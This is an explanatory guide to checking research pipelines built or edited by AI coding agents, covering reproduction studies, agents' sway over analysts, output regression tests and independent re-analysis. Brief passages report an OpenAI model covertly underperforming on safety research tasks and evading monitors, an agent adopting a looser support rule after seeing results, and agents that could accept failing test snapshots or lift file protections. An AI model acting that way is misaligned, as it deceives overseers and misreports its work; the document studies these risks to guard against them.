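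In this case the choices made little difference to the conclusion. The average estimate was close to zero for both humans and agents. Claude Code concluded that the evidence supported the hypothesis in two of its 20 runs and Codex did so in three, as did 8 of 72 human teams. An undisclosed choice does less harm when most reasonable analyses agree, but a researcher who runs only one analysis cannot know whether other reasonable analyses would agree with it.

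### Deciding what counts as support

Another choice often left unspecified is how to interpret the regression estimates. If immigration has a significant negative effect on two of a study's six outcomes, one researcher might report support for the hypothesis and another might not. In some of its plans, Claude Code set a rule for this in advance, such as requiring a significant negative effect on at least four of the six outcomes.

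Alizadeh and colleagues also ran each agent 20 times with a confirmatory prompt, which told it to explore other defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis:

| | Claude Code, ordinary prompt | Claude Code, confirmatory prompt | Codex, ordinary prompt | Codex, confirmatory prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of estimates that were negative and significant | 19% | 26% | 23% | 25% |
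| Runs that concluded the hypothesis was supported | 10% | 90% | 15% | 25% |

Claude Code's estimates barely changed between the two sets of runs, but its conclusions reversed. Anyone who compared only the coefficients would have thought the prompt had almost no effect.

The researchers attribute the reversal mainly to plans that omitted a rule for reaching a conclusion. With the confirmatory prompt, 12 of Claude Code's 20 plans had no such rule. Since 18 of the 20 runs ended in support, at least 10 of the 12 without a rule and at least six of the eight with one must have done so. With the ordinary prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule ended in support. Having a rule therefore gave little protection under the confirmatory prompt, perhaps because the agent could write one that was easier to meet. In one run, for instance, the agent decided after seeing the results that 16 of 18 effects in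 the expected direction amounted to support.

The agent was following its instructions here, so the result shows how much a request can change a conclusion rather than how often an agent does this unprompted. A milder prompt, which told the agent that it believed immigration reduces support for social policy, left the average estimates almost unchanged. The number of runs that found support for the hypothesis rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, which could easily be chance. The experiment covers only one research question, and the stronger prompt had little effect on Codex. A researcher can easily avoid the risk by leaving the hoped-for result out of the request and writing down what would count as support before the agent starts.

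### Forty-eight papers without their code

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) tested reproduction without the original code on a wider range of research. They used 48 economics and political science papers whose results other researchers had already reproduced with the original code. A language model turned each paper into a description of its methods, without the results. An agent received this description, the data and empty copies of the tables, and wrote Python scripts to fill in the tables. The rules barred the agent from opening the paper or the original code, and the team audited its activity for violations.

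The team tried seven combinations of language model and agent software. The coefficients they produced had the correct sign 75% to 91% of the time, whereas always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. In the best combination, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 running in the open-source program OpenCode, more than 80% of the coefficients were within 1.96 published standard errors of the original. These figures exclude the 12% to 33% of coefficients that the agents failed to produce.

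Some gaps were small enough to miss on a careful reading. Two papers did not specify which codes in the data stood for Democrats. For one, Claude Code assumed 100, while OpenCode with GPT-5.4 correctly assumed 200. For the other, Claude Code took A1 and A2 to mean support for Democrats, but the correct codes were A4 and A5. The regression runs with either guess, but a wrong guess reverses the sign of the party difference if the chosen codes stand for the opposing party. A third paper reported an F-statistic, which measures how strongly one set of variables predicts another, without specifying the version. Claude Code computed a standard version, but the published table used a different one.

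Kohler and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to identify the causes of discrepancies in the weaker reproductions. It attributed the largest share to papers whose descriptions of their code were vague or wrong, and the second largest to agents that misread or ignored those descriptions. Missing data and faulty summaries of the papers accounted for much of the rest.

This ranking is uncertain. When GPT-5.4 and Claude judged the same 334 discrepancies, GPT-5.4 attributed 33% to the agent and Claude attributed 45%. People who checked 49 of GPT-5.4's attributions confirmed 33, rejected six and were unsure about the other ten. The categories also overlap. For one table, several agents replaced the paper's statistical method with a simpler one, and GPT-5.4 attributed some of these cases to the agent and others to the paper. The finding that stronger agents made fewer errors of their own is more reliable.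 For Claude Code and for OpenCode with GPT-5.4, both judges attributed only 16% to 23% of the discrepancies to the agent. As agents improve, more of the remaining differences should come from rules that the paper never stated.

Repeated runs show roughly how much the guesses vary. Claude Code and Codex each reproduced 20 of the papers three times. Most tables were about equally accurate each time, but when the team compared two runs' estimates of the same coefficient, 25% to 32% of the pairs differed by more than 1.96 published standard errors. A researcher who runs the agent once sees only one of the estimates it could have produced. Disagreement between runs can be a sign that the instructions left a rule unspecified.

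### Whether analysts notice

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) observes that researchers who work with an agent usually assume they still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen and colleagues tested this assumption with 50 professional analysts who specialize in causal inference. Each analyst used Claude Code to estimate how much an advisory program had raised productivity at a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended either expanding or ending the program. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

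The analysts had to make four decisions along the way, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the list:

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Adjusting for differences between farms, or comparing changes over time |
| Farms covered | All members, or only those enrolled in the program |
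| Weighting | Every farm counts equally, or farms count in proportion to their production |

Any of these could determine the recommendation. Suppose 90 small farms gain 1% each and ten large farms, which together grow half the crop, gain 8% each. The average gain is 1.7% if every farm counts equally and 4.5% if farms are weighted by production, so the program passes the board's test only with production weighting.

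For each analyst, a separate coin flip determined which option the agent would favor in each decision, and a fifth flip did the same for the final recommendation. The analysts did not know this. According to the German site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), hidden instructions told the agent to argue for its assigned option, but to stay honest, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

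Across four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If the decisions were independent, about 55% of analysts would have followed the agent on all four. Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. IT之家 reports that none of experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence.

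The direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend an option when the agent favored it (p = 0.069). But the earlier decisions had already shaped the estimate behind the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

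When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and people naturally give an argument they find convincing as their reason, so the omission does not mean that they were hiding something. But a reader of these justifications would not learn that the agent would have argued for the opposite option if the coin had landed the other way.

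The team registered the trial's analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, as KIberblick points out. This makes the borderline results harder to trust, although late changes to the plan are unlikely to explain an effect as large as the one on the analytical decisions. The farms were fictional, the task took about an hour, and nobody had a reputation or a real program at stake. The agent was also instructed to argue for one side, unlike an ordinary coding agent, so the 86% may overstate how far analysts follow an agent's normal advice. However, these analysts could read the agent's case and disagree with it, which a researcher cannot do when an agent chooses a weighting without mentioning it.

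Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. IT之家 also reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. All 50 participants in the trial used the agent, so we cannot tell from the trial's coin flips whether the agent caused this difference. If it did, an agent could reduce mistakes while taking over the analyst's choices.

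The research team suggests agents should present the best case for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Turner recommends a standing instruction file that requires the agent to state each choice and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Both suggestions would at least bring the choice to the researcher's attention, but most participants in the trial followed the agent even after hearing its reasons.

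### When the instructions point out the gap

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists think aloud as they worked with an agent. Participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, a task that a large US software company had used in hiring. The instructions told them that the data did not record who had left, so they had to find a substitute.

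By default, the agent invented substitute outcome labels from the same variables it then used for prediction. It might, for example, label people with few meetings and few emails as having left, and then "predict" departures from meetings and emails. Such a model is highly accurate because it recovers the agent's rule, but it provides no information about who actually leaves. Of the 20 participants, 15 submitted a trained model, and 11 of those models had this flaw.

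Participants with more expertise in data science more often broke the task into parts and questioned the agent's output, while those with less expertise more often left the important decisions to the agent. Participants who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to submit an invalid solution. Those who trusted the agent more were more confident and satisfied, but their work was no better.

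The study is small, and Ma and colleagues present its patterns as hypotheses for later research. Participants probably did worse because of the time limit, since job applicants had several days for the same task. The study still adds to the trial of 50 analysts, where every option was defensible, because here the agent's default was plainly wrong. Most of the models that participants submitted contained the error, even though the instructions had warned about the missing data.

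### Mistakes, undisclosed choices and deliberately poor work

A circular prediction model and a wrong code for Democrats are mistakes that anyone with the right documentation would reject, and they should be corrected. Weighting farms by production is a defensible choice, but it becomes a problem if neither the researcher nor the reader knows about it. The remedy is to disclose the choice and show the result under the alternative.

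Deliberately poor work is different because the agent could do better. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that its model GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks described as safety research, compared with about 16% on matched tasks described as research on making AI more capable. The model did not disclose the weaker work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The weaker work was associated with the model's ethical doubts.

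This explanation isn't needed to account for the reproduction studies' results. The agents could rarely match Brady and Finnigan's numbers from a description, but they matched them once they had the code, which suggests that they lacked information rather than effort.

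## Comparing outputs before and after a code change

A working script specifies every choice that a paper leaves open, and its outputs reflect all of those choices. Before an agent reorganizes the script, the researcher can save its outputs as a baseline and later compare them with the new version's. This comparison is called an output regression test. Developers use "regression" to mean that something that used to work no longer does, which is unrelated to the statistical method.

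### The procedure

1. Run the old pipeline twice from the raw data without editing it, and note which outputs differ between the runs.
2. Remove the causes of those differences, run the pipeline again and save its outputs as the baseline.
3. Let the agent edit a copy of the project.
4. Delete the intermediate files and run the new version from the raw data.
5. Compare every saved output with the baseline, using rules chosen before the edit.
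6. Explain each difference, and correct the code if the difference is a mistake.
7. Have a person decide whether the new outputs become the next baseline.

Without the first step, a researcher may blame the agent for differences that the old pipeline produces by itself. The World Bank's *reprun* automates this step for Stata. It runs a script twice, records the state of the random-number generator, the sort order and the data after every line, and flags the lines where any of these differ between runs. In one example, a script sorts cars by fuel economy and numbers the rows. Some cars have the same fuel economy, so the numbering changes from run to run until the script also sorts by model name. The documentation advises against fixing the seed that Stata uses to order tied rows, because this hides the problem without removing it. Adding a tiebreaker can change the study's results, so the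 researcher should approve it and save the baseline afterward.

Two runs can match by coincidence. If a result depends on which of two tied rows comes first, two runs will agree half the time, and five runs will all agree about 6% of the time. San Martin, who presented the World Bank's tools to Stata users, says that code that is stable on one computer can give different results on another. It is therefore best to run the old and new versions of the code on the same computer with the same package versions.

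The fourth step matters because pipelines often save a cleaned dataset halfway through. If the agent's new cleaning script fails to save its file, the regression script may read the old one. The test would then compare the old results with themselves and pass.

When outputs differ, the researcher can work forward from the data import to the first stage that does not match, since later differences may all follow from that one, and then trace one affected person's data through both versions. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, collects eight case studies of agents that edited or rewrote research software, mostly in biology. One team used an agent to rewrite a program that matches RNA fragments to a genome. To get beyond 90% agreement with the original, the team had to follow individual fragments through both programs.

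The last step needs a person because accepting a new baseline is easy. In R, testthat reports a changed output as a failure, and the user can either fix the bug or accept the change. One command, snapshot_accept(), accepts every change at once. An agent told to make all the tests pass could simply run it.

### What to save at each stage

A baseline that contains only the paper's tables can show that something changed but not where. Saving outputs from each stage costs little, because the script can write them to a file as it runs:

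| Stage | What to save | Example of an error it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Import | Number of rows and columns, and a checksum of the raw file | The script reads an older release of the survey |
| Recodes | Frequency table of each category, including missing values; mean, minimum and maximum of each numeric variable | Refusals count as incomes of 999,996 |
| Filters | Rows and people left after each filter | A filter removes nobody |
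| Merges | Matched rows, and unmatched rows from each file | Workers in a merged region disappear |
| Cleaned data | The whole dataset, with a unique key for each row | The script keeps the wrong job for 50 people |
| Models | Sample size, coefficients and standard errors, with all their digits | One model loses a control variable |
| Tables and figures | The exported files and the numbers behind each figure | The wrong model appears in the main table |

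A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, which almost always changes if the contents do.

Frequency tables made with Stata's tabulate, R's table() or pandas' value_counts() leave out missing values by default. If a code change turned 40 "don't know" answers into missing values, the only sign in the table would be a smaller total.

Comparing the cleaned data is the most thorough check before the modelling stage. The comparison should match rows on a unique key, such as the person number, or the person number and wave in a panel. Matching by position would produce thousands of false differences if the new script sorts the data differently. Tabulating the old values of each changed variable against the new ones also helps locate errors. If 80 people move from "yes" to "no" and nobody moves the other way, that pattern is nearly enough to identify the faulty line.

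Agents often rename variables when they tidy a script, so the comparison also needs a list that matches old names to new ones. The researcher should check this list, because a wrong pairing could hide an error or make it look as if there is one when there isn't.

### How close is close enough

Counts, categories and identifiers should match exactly. Coefficients and standard errors may not, because computers store most decimal numbers only approximately, and adding them in a different order can change the last digits. The Stata Blog's *Programming an estimation command in Stata* (2016) ran the same regression on eight processors and then on one, and the coefficients differed by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. When two commands used different algorithms to fit the same model, the difference was about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

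The usual rule is to accept a new number if

|new − old| ≤ a + r × |old|

where *a* is an absolute tolerance and *r* is a relative one. The relative part allows larger differences for larger numbers. The absolute part is there for values at or near zero, where the relative part allows almost nothing.

The defaults in pandas are r = 0.00001 and a = 0.00000001. Suppose the baseline coefficient in the commuting study is −0.0521 points of life satisfaction for every ten minutes. The largest acceptable difference is then 0.00000001 + 0.00001 × 0.0521 = 0.000000531.

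| New coefficient | Difference from the baseline | Result | As printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.0521002 | 0.0000002 | Pass | −0.052 |
| −0.0521009 | 0.0000009 | Fail | −0.052 |
| −0.0518 | 0.0003 | Fail | −0.052 |

A tolerance this strict can catch changes in the sample, which usually shift a coefficient by much more than rounding errors do. Suppose 1,970 people are in the regression, their commutes have a standard deviation of 20 minutes, and satisfaction typically differs from the model's prediction by 1.5 points. Dropping one typical person would change the coefficient by about 0.00004, roughly 700 times the allowed difference, but the table would still print −0.052.

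The same defaults can be far too lenient for very small numbers. The documentation for NumPy, a Python package for numerical work, warns that its default absolute tolerance treats 0.000000001 and 0.000000002 as close. A model that includes the square of annual income might have a coefficient of −0.0000000002 on that term. If a rewrite reversed the coefficient's sign, the difference of 0.0000000004 would be well below the absolute tolerance. The researcher can avoid this by measuring income in thousands or by choosing a smaller *a*. Stata's mreldif() function has the same weakness, because using it is equivalent to applying this rule with *a* equal to *r*.

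Researchers should choose the tolerances before they see the new results. Someone who has already found a difference of 0.0003 may be tempted to decide that 0.001 is close enough. In the projects that Li and colleagues describe, teams that did not expect exact equality fixed their tolerances or other criteria in advance. In one project, an agent sped up a DNA sequencing simulator by 31%, and the new version's outputs had to match the original's byte for byte, so there was no tolerance to choose.

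If a script uses random numbers, the old and new versions should start from the same seed. If the draws still differ, as they do after a translation into another programming language, the researcher can compare the new result with the old script's results from many seeds.

### Tools for Stata, R and Python

Stata's built-in command for comparing datasets checks values row by row, can list every difference, and returns an error code if it finds any (Stata, *cf*). It does not compare labels. Because it matches rows by position, both files need to be sorted on the person number first. It checks only the variables in the open file, so the researcher should open the baseline and compare the new file with it. Otherwise, a variable that the agent deleted would go unnoticed. In *CFOUT*, Knight and White (2011) describe an add-on that matches rows on an identifier instead and can save the differences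 to a file.

For model results, Stata users can have the mkassert command write the checks. In an example from The Stata Blog, it produces a script that stops unless the sample size is exactly 505 and the coefficients and variances match the expected values within a tolerance of 10⁻¹². Such checks work better than comparing saved logs, according to *Statistical software certification* (2001), StataCorp's account of how it tests its own software. StataCorp compared new logs with certified ones, but this rarely revealed a problem. It relied mainly on scripts that checked for the expected results and stopped if they did not appear.

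Stata's documentation for *assert* notes that a check on a subgroup passes by default if the subgroup has no rows. A test that all carers have a valid income would therefore pass if a faulty recode had left no carers in the data. The "null" option makes the test fail in that case.

In R, diffdf compares two data frames, matches rows by key, and reports differences in values, column names, data types and the number of rows. It began as a quality-control tool for the pharmaceutical industry. In *Dataframe Difference Tool*, Gower-Page and Martin list its default tolerance as about 0.000000015. For model results, testthat can save an output on the first run and compare it with later outputs. Its expect_snapshot() function saves text as R prints it, so digits that R does not print are lost. According to RDocumentation, expect_snapshot_value() saves the values themselves and accepts a numerical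 tolerance.

In Python, the pandas function assert_frame_equal() compares two tables. If the person number is the row label, this code matches people even when the order of the rows has changed:

```
old = pd.read_parquet("baseline/clean.parquet").set_index("person")
new = pd.read_parquet("output/clean.parquet").set_index("person")
pd.testing.assert_frame_equal(new, old, check_like=True)
```

According to the pandas documentation, the function compares whole numbers exactly only if the user has not set a tolerance. If a researcher sets r = 0.00001 for the coefficients and uses the same command for a table of sample sizes, the function would accept 200,002 people in place of 200,000.

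### A changed subgroup behind an unchanged headline

Suppose the commuting survey asks whether people care for a sick or elderly relative. Answers are coded 1 for a relative at home, 2 for a relative living elsewhere and 3 for no. The old script counts people with code 1 or 2 as carers. While shortening the recodes, the agent writes a rule that counts only people with code 1.

The main model controls for caring, and an appendix reports a separate estimate for carers. The researcher saved the main table as the baseline but forgot to save the appendix estimate.

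| Output | Old script | New script |
|---|---|---|
| People in the main model | 1,970 | 1,970 |
| Effect of ten extra minutes, as printed | −0.052 | −0.052 |
| The same effect with more digits | −0.0521 | −0.0518 |
| Carers in the frequency table | 200 | 120 |
| Effect among carers (standard error) | −0.09 (0.053) | −0.15 (0.068) |

Nobody has left the sample and the printed coefficient is the same, but the appendix result has gone from insignificant to significant at the 5% level. The 80 people who care for someone elsewhere are now in the comparison group, and commuting had no effect on their satisfaction.

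Comparing the main coefficient at full precision would have exposed the error here, but only because the model controls for caring. Without that control, the coefficient would match to the last digit, so no tolerance could detect the error. The frequency table shows the error in either case and also points to the recode.

### What matching outputs can miss

An output regression test checks whether numbers have changed, not whether they were right. If Karraker and Latham had run one while tidying their script, it would have passed every version that counted dropouts as divorces and failed a corrected one. R-bloggers' *Snapshot Testing in R* (2026) warns that anyone who accepts the first baseline without reading it may have "pinned a bug in place". The researcher should therefore check the baseline against the codebook and published statistics before saving it. In Karraker and Latham's case,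 the 32% divorce rate among couples over 50 was high enough to warrant checking.

Summary measures can also hide differences that matter. In one project from Li and colleagues, an agent rewrote a statistical package that models how customers' preferences vary. The new version's predictions had a correlation of 0.991 with the original's, but for 11 of 14 coefficients, the average across customers was off by more than a quarter of a standard deviation. In an extension of the same package, the averages that the team compared matched well, but an error biased a covariance parameter that the team had not compared.

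The rewritten RNA program agreed with the original on more than 99.8% of a test set of 10,000 fragments. But according to AgentPedia (2026), using it in a full analysis exposed a wrong count of unmatched fragments, shifted quality scores and missing fields that made later estimates worse. The equivalent precaution in a research pipeline is to compare the final tables as well as the cleaned data, even if the agent edited only the cleaning script.

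Checksums can also miss changes. Stata's datasignature command summarizes a dataset in a short code, but the World Bank team avoids using it to compare runs because the code does not depend on the order of values within each column. If a script swapped the treatment groups of 109 people with those of 109 others, as happened in the vaping trial, the signature might not change. Matching people across the two datasets by a key and comparing their values would reveal all 218 changes.

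The comparison script can also contain errors. In another of the eight case studies, a faulty check reported a problem that did not exist, and the agent changed correct code in response. A check that misses a real problem is harder to notice, because the test passes. One precaution is to break a copy of the pipeline on purpose, for instance by deleting the line that sets 999,996 to missing, and confirm that the test fails.

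### A migration accepted on matching outputs

MHCflurry predicts which protein fragments a cell will display to the immune system. Researchers use it to look for cancer vaccine targets, among other things. It relied on an old version of the machine-learning library TensorFlow, and several attempts to replace TensorFlow had failed. Between late January and mid-March 2026, its maintainers used Claude Code and Codex to move it to another library, PyTorch. The agents changed nearly 10,000 lines in about 130 files.

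In one of the case studies that Li and colleagues collected, the maintainers describe testing the migration on 315 combinations of protein fragments and immune-system gene variants that they chose. They required the old and new versions to agree on every predicted quantity within small absolute and relative differences. The new version could load the parameters the old model had learned, so both versions made predictions from the same trained model and the comparison did not include random differences from retraining. A social scientist can similarly isolate one stage by running the new regression script on the old cleaned data.

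Getting the two libraries' predictions to match took much longer than writing the code. Many discrepancies came from differences in default settings, much like those between Stata and R. The agents took turns writing and reviewing code, and each caught errors that the other had missed. Even so, the maintainers had to question the agents' work repeatedly before the discrepancies were resolved.

The MHCflurry package page lists version 2.2.0 as the first release to use PyTorch. The published trained models did not change, and the project's README says that this version "produces equivalent predictions" from them, so users should not have to change their own code. The maintainers made this assessment themselves. The collection of cases came from OpenAI, which sells Codex, and was not a representative sample, so the cases show that this method can work but not how often it does.

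### Why one dataset is almost enough for a finished study

MHCflurry's users can enter a practically unlimited number of protein fragments, so matching outputs on 315 combinations leave some doubt about the rest. Tests of general software always have this problem, which is why rewritten code can pass weak tests and still behave differently from the original.

*Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (Kachroo, Hui and colleagues, 2026) defines two programs as equivalent only relative to a stated set of inputs, a list of outputs to compare and assumptions about the computing environment. A finished study has only one input, its dataset, so the paper's findings are unchanged if the old and new pipelines produce the same value for every reported number on that dataset. The two scripts might treat a 130-year-old respondent differently, but this doesn't affect the findings if the survey has no such respondent.

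This argument no longer holds when the data change. Suppose a survey has waves up to 2012, and the old script applies a new set of education codes only to the 2012 wave, while the agent's version applies them from 2012 onward. The two scripts give identical results until the 2014 wave is added, when their results differ and only one can be right. The same problem arises when the survey organization issues a corrected file, when another team reuses the cleaning script, or when a reviewer asks for a different age range.

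The simplest protection is to keep the old script. When a new wave arrives, the researcher can run both scripts on it and compare the outputs again before relying on the new script. A few invented rows can also help, such as a person aged exactly 65, a household with no match in the second file and one respondent for each missing-value code.

### Separate commits, a list of choices and locked files

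A comparison is easiest to interpret when the expected difference is zero. Researchers can save the state of a project as a commit in version-control software such as Git, with a message explaining what changed. Refactoring and changes to the analysis should go into separate commits, because when one commit contains both, researchers can easily attribute an accidental difference to the intended change. After a refactoring commit, any difference beyond the tolerance needs an explanation. Before an analytic change, the researcher can write down which outputs should change. For example, switching to a different type of standard error should leave the coefficients and sample sizes unchanged.

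If the agent finds a bug while refactoring, it should report the bug and preserve the old behavior until the refactored code has passed the test. The researcher can then approve the fix separately, see how much it affects the results and save a new baseline.

A researcher can check the code against a written list of analytic choices. In *Integration and Collaboration in AI Research Work*, the economist paulgp asked Claude Code to study how shares perform after a company goes public. The agent was instructed to commit at every checkpoint, tabulate the sample size at each stage, and keep a file listing each choice, the rejected alternatives and its confidence. After about 25 minutes, it reported that the shares had returned 19.7% less than the market over three years.

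The file of choices also listed a check of this result with a second measure of returns, but the agent had not run it. When the economist asked for the missing analysis, the second measure gave a similar figure of −17.8%. paulgp recommends giving agents smaller tasks, reviewing one commit at a time and having a person sign off on the work.

The agent should not be able to edit the raw data or the baseline. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* distinguishes who supplies the expected results from who may change them. In a refactoring, the old pipeline supplies them, and only the researcher should be able to change them. The manual for Stata's *datasignature* similarly recommends keeping a dataset's signature in a separate file that a human assistant never receives, because an assistant who has both the dataset and the signature could change both, perhaps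 while trying to help.

Marking files as read-only may not be enough, because an agent running under the researcher's own account can often remove the restriction. Keeping a copy where the agent cannot reach it is safer. The agent can still see a list of differences while it works, which helps it find mistakes. For the final comparison, the researcher should run the new pipeline in a folder that does not contain the baseline, which also prevents a script from copying the old numbers instead of calculating them.

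## Independent re-analysis and code review

An output regression test cannot find an error that was already in the old script. Finding one requires an independent reimplementation or a code review. In an independent reimplementation, a second analyst or agent rewrites the analysis from its description, without seeing the first code, and compares the results. In a code review, a person or an AI model reads the existing code and looks for mistakes. Either is best done before an agent refactors the pipeline, since a faithful refactoring keeps every old mistake.

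### What the second analyst must not see

A reimplementation is useful only if mistakes cannot pass from the first version to the second. An analyst who has read the old script may well repeat its errors, such as counting dropouts as divorces. Someone who knows the published results can keep changing the code until it produces the expected number.

| Material | Give it to the second analyst? | Reason |
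|---|---|---|
| Raw data and codebook | Yes | The analysis has to start somewhere |
| Written list of analytic choices | Yes, without results | Otherwise the second analyst has to guess |
| Tables with labels but no numbers | Yes | Both versions then report the same quantities |
| Old script | No | It contains any coding errors |
| Paper and old results | No | They give away the answers |
| Cleaned data | Only to check the regressions | It contains the effects of every earlier recode, filter and merge |
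| First agent's notes and chat history | No | They may repeat its misunderstandings |

In early versions of the system that Kohler and colleagues built to reproduce papers without their original code, agents that could see the results often copied them. The final version barred agents from using the paper and the original code, but both were still on the same computer, so the team also audited the runs. A program scanned every file path and web address the agent had used, and a language model rated each run for violations. People inspected suspicious runs and repeated any with a leak. The team also checked for results that an agent had typed into its script instead of calculating them. A researcher with one study to check can avoid most of this work by running the second agent on a computer that does not hold the old files.

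When the two versions disagree, the cause may be a mistake in either one, a gap in the description or a difference between software packages. An agent can help find the lines responsible. In the same project, people checked 53 differences that a language model had flagged between original and rewritten code, and confirmed 49 as meaningful. They agreed with the model much less often about the causes, so a person should decide which version is right.

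### A broadband study with a second agent

In *Already Being Built*, Wallsten (2026) estimated how much of the new internet service in areas that six US programs subsidized would have arrived without the subsidies. Anthropic's Claude assembled the data, wrote and ran the code, and drafted text. Wallsten, an economist at the Technology Policy Institute, chose the questions, designs and comparison groups, and read some but not all of the code. The hundred-page study took about two weeks, and he estimates that it would once have taken him a year with a research assistant.

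*What I Learned Running a Hundred-Page Empirical Study With AI* (Wallsten, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex wrote its own code for every family of regressions in the study. Of the 563 numbers in the tables, counting repeats, 561 matched to the last printed digit. The other two differed because of rounding when converting coefficients to percentages. This is strong evidence that the regression code did what the written methods described.

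The evidence for the earlier steps is weaker, because Codex started from the data that Claude had already assembled. It checked substantial parts of the data construction against the written methods but did not rebuild all the data from the raw files. In the largest auction program that Wallsten studied, the share of locations that could buy fast service rose by 49 percentage points in subsidized areas and 30 points in comparison areas. If a tenth of the locations in the comparison group were actually subsidized locations that had been mislabeled, that group's increase would appear to be about 32 points, and the program would look about 2 points less effective. All 563 numbers could still match, because both agents would load the same faulty file.

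A second agent could close much of this gap by building the data for one program from the raw files. That would still not show whether the comparison areas were a good choice. Wallsten chose those areas in this study, and both agents took the choice as given.

### Repeating a pipeline in other languages

The economist Scott Cunningham has Claude Code repeat a whole pipeline in Stata, R and Python, from data cleaning to estimation, and check that the outputs match. *Claude Code 24*, a summary of his blog post on the method, argues that all three versions will rarely be wrong at once if the agent's mistakes in one language are unrelated to its mistakes in another. With a 5% chance of a mistake in each, the chance of a mistake in all three would be 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000.

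Comparing versions of an analysis written in Stata, R and Python is a good way to catch mistakes that come from one language's rules. In Stata, for example, a line that lowers every value above 10 to 10 also turns missing values into 10, but the same line in R or Python does not. The comparison works for steps that always give the same answer, such as merges and ordinary regressions, but less well for methods that use random draws, such as a bootstrap. The agent has to write each version from the description, because if it translates the first script, a wrong sample rule in that script will appear in all three.

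Cunningham also uses a reviewing agent that he calls "Referee 2". According to *Claude Code Part 12*, a summary of another of his posts, he opens a fresh session so that the reviewer starts without the conversation in which the first agent wrote the code. The reviewer receives adversarial instructions, runs five audits and writes a formal report, but never edits the author's code.

Versions in different languages can disagree even if neither script contains a mistake. Cunningham (2026), in *Six Packages, One Estimator*, had Claude Code write 96 scripts that ran the same analysis with six software packages and 16 sets of control variables. The data covered the opening of mental health centers in Brazilian municipalities, and the outcome was the homicide rate. All six packages offer the same general method for comparing places that adopt a policy at different times. The table shows the estimated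 effect from five of them:

| Control variables | did (R) | ddml (R) | differences (Python) | csdid (Stata) | csdid2 (Stata) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Population trend | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 1.15 | 0.47 |
| Three economic variables | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The population variable caused the trouble because its values were around 10 billion, while those of other variables, such as the rural share of the population, were below 1. Computers store only about 16 digits of each number, so calculations that combine such different scales can lose accuracy, and each package handles this differently. With nine of the 16 sets of controls, the R package `did` returned an effect of exactly zero, with no standard error and no warning. The sixth package sometimes left out the controls with no notice in its output.

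Putting all the controls on the same scale removed the zeros, but the packages still disagreed. A few municipalities had extreme values, and the Stata packages use a different variant of the method by default. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from different formulas, although Cunningham presents the package as the only thing that varied.

He recommends starting with a model without controls. If the versions agree on that model and diverge only when controls are added, the cause is more likely to be in the estimation or the control variables than in the outcome or the sample.

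### Why agreement can mislead

The 1 in 8,000 figure assumes that mistakes in the three versions are unrelated. Suppose each version still has a 5% chance of a mistake, but a fifth of that risk comes from a misleading sentence in the description that leads all three to the same wrong answer. The three versions then agree on a wrong answer about 1% of the time, 80 times as often as if their mistakes were unrelated. In an analysis with 100 such steps, the comparison would miss one mistake on average.

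Evidence from general software suggests that agents share mistakes. *Confident and Wrong* gave four models five attempts each at 50 software bugs and found nearly identical wrong fixes from repeated runs. For almost every bug, a model succeeded in all five attempts or in none. GPT-5 submitted five wrong fixes for each of 19 bugs. The fixes resembled each other more in meaning than in wording. GPT-5's failed fixes for the same bug scored 0.85 out of 1 on a measure of similar meaning, compared with 0.53 for fixes to unrelated bugs. They scored 0.27 on a measure of shared text, compared with 0.01 for unrelated bugs.

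Models from different companies often failed on the same bugs. Llama 4 submitted five failed fixes for each of 33 of the 50 bugs, and the study's reported overlap implies that these included about 17 of GPT-5's 19. If the two models had failed independently, the expected number would be 12 or 13. Every model failed every attempt on eight of the bugs. Still, some bugs caused only one model to fail, so a model from a second company is a better check than another run of the first model. These models are now several generations old, and nobody appears to have measured the overlap for research code.

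The success rates of the two models tested changed by less than 2 percentage points when the agent was asked to explain its understanding of the bug before editing anything. Improving what the agents receive is probably more useful. Someone who knows the survey should check the description for ambiguous rules and compare a few basic results with an outside source, such as the official employment rate.

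### A reviewer that only reads

The World Bank tool described by Singh and colleagues is a saved set of instructions that makes an agent review code the same way each time. Their team's members used to review each other's code using standard checklists. About 15 people took part each quarter, but finding the time was difficult. The tool applies more than 60 checks from those checklists whenever a researcher asks.

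The researcher first confirms that the project folder contains no confidential data. The agent then reads the code and documentation, but does not open data, run scripts or edit files. Its report gives the location and severity of each problem and says whether the agent could fix it:

- "Yes" means that the fix is mechanical and needs only the researcher's approval.
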